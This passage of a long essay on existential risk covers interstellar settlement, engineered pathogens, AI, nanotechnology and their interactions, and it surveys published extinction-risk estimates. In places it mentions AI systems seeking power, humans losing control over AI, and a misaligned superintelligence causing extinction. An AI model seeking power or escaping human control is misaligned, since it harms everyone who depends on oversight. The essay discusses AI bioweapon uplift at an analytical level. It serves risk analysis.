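There are also cheaper ways to protect people than building settlements. Stone notes that almost no disaster confined to one planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity. A sealed underground base could protect people even if the land outside were ruined. It would need much the same life-support equipment as a base on Mars, but lorries could deliver the equipment.

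Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who favours space settlement, accepts that refuges on Earth could prolong humanity's survival (Ćirković 2019, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*). But he thinks many such measures could be carried out more efficiently in space, and that humanity will always be fragile if it relies on a single biosphere. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in 100 million per year. That is about one in a million per century, so asteroids alone give people little reason to settle space soon.

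Gottlieb expects the cost of space travel to keep falling. NASA's space shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram carried to orbit, SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of about 20, and the company's ambitious target for its Starship rocket is $10 per kilogram. He adds that people may pay for settlements because they find them inspiring, and that money would not come from the budget for other protections. A settlement might also be useful before it was fully self-sufficient, if its people could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then return to repopulate the Earth.

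For most dangers, refuges on Earth seem a better use of resources for now. Settling as far away as another star adds protection mainly against an enemy that hunts for survivors, a disaster that affects the whole solar system, or the gradual brightening of the Sun, which will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

### Fast craft and lasers as weapons

The energy that makes interstellar travel difficult also makes a fast craft dangerous. At a tenth of light speed, one kilogram of any material carries as much energy as about 108 kilotons of TNT, roughly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The 1,000-tonne ship would carry a million times as much. That is less than a hundredth of the energy of the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, so one such ship could cause a global catastrophe but probably not extinction. To cause extinction, an attacker would need a much heavier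 ship or many ships.

If someone near Proxima Centauri launched the ship, light from its engines would reach Earth after about four years, and people would have another 38 years to prepare. If they missed the launch, they might have very little warning, because the ship would cover the final distance, as far as the Earth is from the Sun, in 83 minutes. They could scatter dust in front of the ship, but only if they knew its path. At the ship's speed, a gram of dust would strike with the energy of 108 tons of TNT.

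The launch laser would be usable as a weapon long before any settlers left. A laser that can accelerate a sail to a fifth of light speed could presumably also destroy satellites. Scientific American reports that Lubin became interested in the technology at a conference mainly about shooting down missiles, and that international cooperation and trust are the only solutions to the danger.

Technology for deflecting asteroids would pose a similar problem, because it could also steer one towards Earth. The political scientist Daniel Deudney emphasises this danger in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Gottlieb replies that defences spread around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and sooner, so the overall risk might fall even if deliberate attacks became more likely.

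### Would distant societies fight?

Asteroids are only one part of Deudney's case against expansion. According to Gottlieb's summary, Deudney also argues that settling space could lead to more violent wars, weaken the restraints on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule easier, produce descendants who are practically aliens to one another, and create unforeseen dangers. Torres drew on Deudney to develop the argument about conflict in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018).

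Torres argues that people on different worlds would evolve differently as they adapted to local conditions and altered their own bodies and minds. Their languages, religions and politics would also drift apart. In time they might find one another impossible to understand, or doubt that the others were conscious. Each society might then build weapons in case of attack, and its neighbours could not tell whether the weapons were for defence. As in an arms race with APM, even a peaceful society might strike first out of fear.

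On Earth, a government can sometimes end this kind of fear by protecting both sides, but Torres thinks no government could do so across interstellar distances. Kevin Kohler, whom Gottlieb cites, estimated from the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that a government can hardly rule places more than about three months away by message, or six months by army. Mars is usually within those limits, but a message takes more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because a victim with many possible enemies might not know which one had attacked.

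Ćirković calls interstellar warfare close to a contradiction in terms. An invader would arrive after a long journey with only what it had carried, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system. There would be little reason to steal resources, because billions of stars would have no owner, and anyone who wanted to spread an ideology could do it much more easily by radio. Rendall adds that societies with little contact have little to fight about, and gives Bolivia and Bhutan as an example.

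These are good reasons to doubt that distant societies would fight for conquest. They are less convincing about a first strike out of fear, because an attacker that only wants to destroy its target does not need to occupy it or bring anything back. Ćirković expects our distant descendants to have left behind the aggression of our evolutionary past, but Torres's argument applies even to peaceful societies if they do not trust one another.

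Ćirković is more persuasive when he says that Torres fails to distinguish between very different kinds of settlement. Messages between neighbouring planets take minutes or hours, and the planets may be close enough to govern. Communication is hardest between distant parts of a galaxy, which people will not settle for a very long time, if ever. He also points out that people will probably become more diverse on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach. If diversity is the danger, Torres's argument would justify repression on Earth as well as staying out of space. Gottlieb similarly thinks that people will alter their bodies whether or not they leave Earth.

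### One disaster among many settlements

Stone considers disasters that a single group could start without a war and that would then spread through the galaxy, such as the release of self-copying machines designed to destroy life, a hostile superintelligence, or the collapse of the vacuum. Settlements cannot protect one another from such a disaster, and each new settlement is another place where one could start.

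Suppose 100,000 independent groups each have a one-in-a-million chance of starting such a disaster in a given century. The chance that at least one group starts one in that century is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 9.5%. Over ten centuries, the chance rises to about 63%. Stone concludes that a disaster is practically certain in the long run.

This can be combined with the earlier calculation, in which each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out by itself.

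| Settlements | All die out separately | One starts a galaxy-wide disaster | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Under these invented numbers, humanity would be safest with about six settlements. With 100,000 settlements, it would be in nearly as much danger as on a single planet.

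Stone's conclusion again depends on the risks being independent and constant. If the laws of physics do not allow the vacuum to collapse, nobody can cause it, however many people try. Stone puts the chance that collapse is possible at 50%, so by his estimate the total risk from this cause cannot exceed 50%. The risk might also fall as people learned to prevent such disasters. If it started at about 10% per century and halved every century, the total over all future time would be about 18%. The total would stay limited like this only if the danger from each group fell faster than the number of groups grew.

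It is also uncertain whether anything could destroy a galactic civilisation. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into radiation. Self-copying machines could use less energy by destroying only inhabited places, but defenders could build such machines too. There would be no such defence against a collapse of the vacuum, if one is possible. However, Ćirković points out that the accelerating expansion of the universe could eventually cut off settlements in distant galaxies from one another, and a collapse that began after that could not reach them all.

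Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to prevent these disasters. He thinks this would require a system of government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers, detects every dangerous project, and cannot be overthrown. He admits this sounds authoritarian and comes close to describing God. A single mistake in such a system could also affect every settlement at once, restoring the shared risk that settlement was supposed to remove. A slow first mission would not necessarily make the expansion irreversible, since Stone expects later, faster craft to overtake it.

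### People on Earth and humanity as a whole

Settlement could make human extinction less likely while making life more dangerous for nearly everyone alive. Suppose fast craft raise the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth from 10% to 11% per century, but also allow one independent settlement with its own 10% risk. The risk of human extinction would fall from 10% to 1.1%. Hardly anyone on Earth could leave, however, and those who stayed would face one extra percentage point of risk. For 8.3 billion people, that means 83 million more expected deaths.

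Gottlieb tentatively answers that humanity should settle space, but he has little confidence in the moral and factual assumptions behind this, including those about how much good and suffering the future will contain and how to weigh one against the other. He also says that the argument for settling space to protect humanity doesn't require people to start now. A few fully independent settlements would probably make extinction less likely, mainly by protecting against disasters confined to one planet. A settlement around another star is unlikely for at least a century or two, but powerful lasers and the means to redirect asteroids could arrive much sooner. Working towards interstellar travel may therefore slightly increase the danger to people on Earth at first.

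## How would each technology change the risk from the others?

Adding the extinction risk from AI to the risk from engineered pathogens can count some disasters twice, such as an AI system killing everyone with a pathogen. If someone estimates the risks at 10% and 3%, and 2 percentage points of each come from such disasters, the total is 11%.

Progress in one technology can also change how dangerous another is. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, uses a formula from national security in which risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI could affect all three, for example by helping attackers, making institutions depend on systems they do not understand, and leaving less time to respond. If each factor grew by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high, while better defences that cut each factor by a third would lower the risk by about 70%.

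### AI and engineered pathogens

The best evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters.

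Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial's designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says with some confidence that the effect was not large.

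The trial ended in August 2025, and today's models are much more capable. How much this matters depends on why the older models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes a later analysis of the participants' conversations, which found that the models had often given wrong advice. Better models could correct this even if they couldn't teach laboratory technique.

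AI does much better on written tests. One of the trial's organisers wrote for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on parts of a virology test, novices with AI help scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55–61%. The novices apparently got much less out of the models than the models were capable of. Their scores were also low even with AI help. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that a fourfold improvement on a broader set of biology questions meant getting 17% right, up from 5%.

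Developers are more cautious about their newer models. Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns help with developing new weapons, which takes rare expertise. Anthropic treats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model, as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI has likewise put GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, according to Tokenfeed.

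Deciding whether a model has crossed CB-2 has become harder. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not, but in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, the company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same finding about Mythos 5.1 and noted that the finding depended on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests may be difficult to repeat for every new model.

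These judgements are compatible with the trial because Anthropic is being cautious when it treats a model as reaching CB-1, the models are newer than those in the trial, and someone with technical training can use advice that a beginner could not check. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, although it could not say that they intended harm (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

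For human extinction, CB-2 matters more than CB-1, because someone who copied a known disease would still face all the obstacles to infecting and killing everyone. AI can already help design simple new organisms. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might become medicines, and are very far from a pathogen that could kill everyone.

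AI also helps people defend against biological threats. In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and engineered pathogens. The United States has also introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

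Attackers may still benefit sooner than defenders. Testing and production took nearly all the time needed to develop the first RNA vaccines against COVID-19, so even instant design would have saved little. An attacker doesn't need regulatory approval, but does need to know that the pathogen works, which would be hard to test in secret.

### AI and atomically precise manufacturing

Drexler proposed protein design as the first step towards APM, but it proved so difficult that researchers made disappointing progress for about 40 years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed this obstacle. He still expects a long series of developments, beginning with proteins that work together as systems and continuing through several generations of materials and devices. He thinks design will again be the bottleneck, and that AI will determine how quickly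 the work advances.

The recent success of protein design supports the first part of his claim, but it does not yet show that soft proteins can lead to machines that build with hard materials. AI could search simulated reactions for the ones most likely to work, which might settle part of the dispute with Smalley sooner. Somebody would still have to test those reactions, and there may be few suitable ones to find.

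With faster design, people following APM might also get less warning, because a company whose AI systems did most of the research might get much further before outsiders noticed. That would weaken the case for paying little attention to APM, which rests partly on the expectation of plenty of warning.

APM could speed up AI in turn, because Drexler expects computers built with atomic precision in three dimensions to greatly outperform today's chips. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If APM made computing 1,000 times cheaper, developers could get about four and a half years of that growth at once. Umbrello and Baum warned that this would leave less time to make AI safe. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips today, so governments can restrict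 who buys them. If APM let many others make such chips, AI would also become harder to control.

The effect depends on which technology comes first. If people need a superintelligence to develop atomically precise manufacturing (APM), the cheaper computers that APM makes possible will arrive too late to affect how safely people built the superintelligence.

Drexler is less excited about atomically precise manufacturing than one might expect. He thinks ordinary robots and automated research will have broadly similar effects, and he calls AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary".

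### Lighter ships and machine crews

Drexler expects better materials and production methods to cut the mass and cost of spacecraft by a factor of ten or more. A ship's kinetic energy at a given speed is proportional to its mass, so cutting the 1,000-tonne ship described earlier to 100 tonnes would reduce its energy at a tenth of light speed from eight or nine months of world energy use to less than one month. A ship run by AI systems could also leave out food, air and living space. At the destination, small factories using APM could build more ships from local materials.

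Even so, the dangers of interstellar travel would probably come before its protection against extinction. AI might bring the first launch sooner, and with it the lasers and fast craft that could serve as weapons. But the voyage would still take decades, and a crew of machines would not by itself keep the human species alive.

### A century of progress in a decade

These effects would be harder to manage if several technologies arrived within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely once AI systems can together do about as much research as all human researchers. They estimate that, on current trends, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold each year and the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

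More research does not speed up progress in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from economics:

growth rate of technology = *αS*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Ten times as much research therefore makes progress only about 5.6 times as fast. They set *β* at 2.4 because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort produces growth only about a fifth as fast.

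With these values, a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would produce about three centuries of progress, so their estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list biological weapons, swarms of drones and nanotechnology among the dangers that could follow. People would have to deal with them at ordinary human speed. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also expect robots to build factories and more robots, so industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. A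 country could then produce many more weapons, with or without APM.

The most serious doubt about a tenfold speedup is that many experiments have to happen one after another, and more thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising their estimate of the necessary increase in AI research from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could get more from each experiment and replace some with simulations. But they admit in a footnote that if the benefit of extra research falls off faster than their equation assumes, the case for a tenfold speedup "no longer seems clear".

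The trends may also stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before limits on electricity and other resources stop the growth, and they give only about even odds that AI systems improving their own software would produce accelerating progress. Their calculation begins only when AI matches human researchers overall, and good results on short, well-defined tests don't show when that will happen.

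Their century of progress is also an average across all fields. They write that it could happen with no progress in medicine if subjects such as mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. The risk of extinction depends on which fields speed up. A century of pure mathematics in ten years would probably be fairly safe. New pathogens and APM might come more slowly than the average because they need physical experiments, but so might vaccines, which need experiments too.

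Rapid progress could reduce some risks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which continue as long as the world remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come from a particular transition. If better technology eventually ended the danger of nuclear war, faster progress would mean fewer years of exposure to it. But people would also have less time to prepare for a step such as building the first superintelligence.

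### Changing the order of arrival

In 2002, Bostrom proposed that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to permanently stop a technology with large commercial uses, but that people might be able to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted better vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons, and defences against replicators before many countries could build replicators.

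In 2003 Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it might help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the principle into advice for governments, companies and charitable funders. It recommends considering technologies together, because some make others less dangerous, and favouring safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A safety technology makes a risky technology less harmful, such as a modification that stops an engineered microbe from surviving outside a laboratory. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from the risky technology. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it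 replaces coal.

The order in which the technologies arrive could matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose cheap biological weapons will exist in ten years. Developers could build a superintelligence just before then, with a 10% chance that it is misaligned and causes extinction, or take 20 years longer to reduce that chance to 5%. An aligned superintelligence would provide defences that end the biological danger, but until it arrives, the weapons have a chance *r* of causing extinction each year. If developers take the extra 20 years, the total risk of extinction is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>.

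| Yearly risk from the weapons (*r*) | Total risk if AI comes just before them | Total risk if AI comes 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.27% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 7% |

Building AI first is safer only if the weapons' yearly risk is above about 0.27%, which is about 24% per century. That would be surprisingly high, given how hard it would be for a disease to kill everyone. But the threshold depends on how much people would reduce the AI risk in the extra 20 years. If they reduced it only from 10% to 9.5%, building AI first would be safer whenever the weapons' risk was above roughly 3% per century.

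The two arrival dates are probably linked, though the example treats them as independent. AI that can help design a pathogen will probably exist before AI that can protect everyone from one, so faster AI progress could make the weapons arrive sooner too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some dangers will come before an aligned superintelligence can help with them. This is a good reason to develop vaccines, detection and protective equipment now, whatever the safest date for superintelligence is.

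### Can anyone steer the order?

The usual objection is that nobody controls the order of inventions. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that someone will invent a technology once the necessary knowledge exists, whoever pays for it. A company or country that holds back may lose to a rival. People can also misjudge which technologies are protective. For example, a program that recognises engineered pathogens might help someone design one that it would miss.

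The history of solar power suggests that people have at least some control over how soon a technology develops. Governments subsidised solar power long before it could compete with fossil fuels. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, by about 20% each time total installed capacity doubled. With fewer early buyers, the same fall would probably have taken longer.

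Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. They add that protective technologies can be useful even after a harmful one is widespread. A small change in timing may also be enough to help, since a vaccine ready a year before a pandemic can save far more people than one ready a year after it starts.

The objection applies more strongly to slowing a technology down than to speeding one up. One government can buy respirators or pay for better detection without anyone else's agreement. A delay usually requires everyone able to do the work to cooperate, which was a problem for the treaty banning biological weapons and is a problem for pauses in AI training. Delay is more promising when few groups could do the work and they would gain little from it, as with mirror bacteria.

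People can also restrict who has access to a technology without changing when it arrives. FAS recommends delaying and restricting broad access to AI capabilities that favour attackers, while strengthening the use of AI in defence. Anthropic already limits what Opus 5.5 will do in areas of biology that people could use for harm as well as good. These limits could also hinder vaccine researchers unless they can get access another way. For example, Google DeepMind is considering giving Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its most capable models.

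## How likely is extinction from each technology?

Most published estimates of extinction risk concern AI, and they range from almost zero to near certainty. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. There are far fewer estimates for engineered pathogens, only a handful for atomically precise manufacturing, and no credible ones for interstellar travel.

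### Where the numbers come from

Some of the oldest figures come from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The survey asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median answer of 19% for extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They advised readers to treat the results with caution.

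In a 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report on twelve risks, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They put the chance from AI at 0–10%, a range so wide that it mainly reflected their uncertainty.

After several years of study, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within about a century, and engineered pandemics a one in thirty chance. These figures are his personal judgement, and he thought the true values could easily be three times higher or lower. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, so his figures for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

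The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

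The most elaborate attempt to estimate these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. The website Metaculus also hosts running forecasts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the average forecast there in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

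In the table, the first four rows cover only extinction or near-extinction. The last three also include outcomes that people could survive.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts in each field | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1% | Not asked |
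| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | Not asked |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Users of the site | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% | No figure | No figure |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The two authors | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2115 | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | The author | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | No separate figure |
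| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

The estimates differ less on the order of the risks than on their size. Extinction from AI is about three times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens according to the 2008 survey, Ord and the tournament's experts, and 38 times as likely according to its superforecasters. All the pathogen estimates predate the 2024 warning about mirror life, so they probably include little or no risk from it.

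For APM, the 2008 figure for weapons is 500 times the 2015 figure. Both are more than ten years old, and the 2008 figure dates from when nanotechnology was still among the most prominent existential risks, so neither is a good basis for a decision.

None of these sources gives a figure for interstellar travel. The most closely related item in the 2008 survey was a suggestion from respondents that space probes might bring something harmful back to Earth. An estimate for this century would mostly reflect the low chance that anyone sends a large, fast craft by 2100. Stone's claim that disaster is practically certain applies to unlimited time, not to this century.

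The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work mostly concerns smaller disasters. In a survey of 46 specialists, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The answers to these questions can't be used as estimates of extinction risk.

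Individual researchers have recently given higher figures for AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also mentions a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak publicly, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

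### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The organisers found the experts through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 experts specialised in AI and 14 in biological risks.

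Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, either experts or superforecasters, and later joined teams that mixed the two. They could win prizes for persuasive written arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, in which participants also had to predict the answers of other experts and superforecasters and scored better the closer they came.

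Participants answered the questions about extinction from pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biological-risk experts completed the second survey, so a couple of different participants could have changed the median a lot.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

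| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For AI by 2100, the result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. For engineered pathogens, they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.8%, but the implied chance of that catastrophe ending in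 extinction is 33% for the experts and only about 1% for the superforecasters. Given how hard it would be for a disease to reach everyone, the superforecasters' answer seems closer to the evidence.

Participants mostly made familiar arguments about AI. The less worried ones cited the difficulty of reaching remote survivors, while the more worried ones cited power-seeking by AI systems and added that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

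Disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human workers at low cost would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

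*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The paper suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, especially when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

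The format probably made persuasion harder. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

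By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

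The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

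The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a good reason for them to expect advanced AI sooner. But their answers imply that even if they were certain it would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk would rise only to about 1%. Whether that is too low depends on questions about motives, control and survival that can't be answered from the results of a mathematics contest.

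### An estimate from 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 human researchers. Asked to choose the most likely cause from four options, the models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive.

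Such close agreement is weaker evidence from language models than it would be from 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and their developers also train them in how to respond. Although the explanations were brief, 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

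If *n* estimates have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer, but the models' shared sources suggest that it is high. Their answers could also make the problem worse if people publish them and later models learn from what was published.

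### Wording, selection and anchoring

Small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment specifically through people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median estimate of 10%. The median was only 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, although the broader outcome must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that mentioning a cause makes it seem more probable.

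The survey's dates were inconsistent too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when machines would match human workers gave median dates more than 69 years apart.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some ask respondents to assume machines will outperform people at every task. The 5% figure comes from a question without that assumption, so the second objection does not apply to it directly. Refusals like his could also have biased the results, since only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part.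 If worried researchers made up 10% of the field and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 18% of the replies. The bias could instead run the other way, since people excited about AI may be keener to answer surveys about its future.

Estimates can depend more on who answers than on anything else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had come to a talk at Harvard University answered almost the same question. Even before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. Selection may also have affected the tournament's results, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

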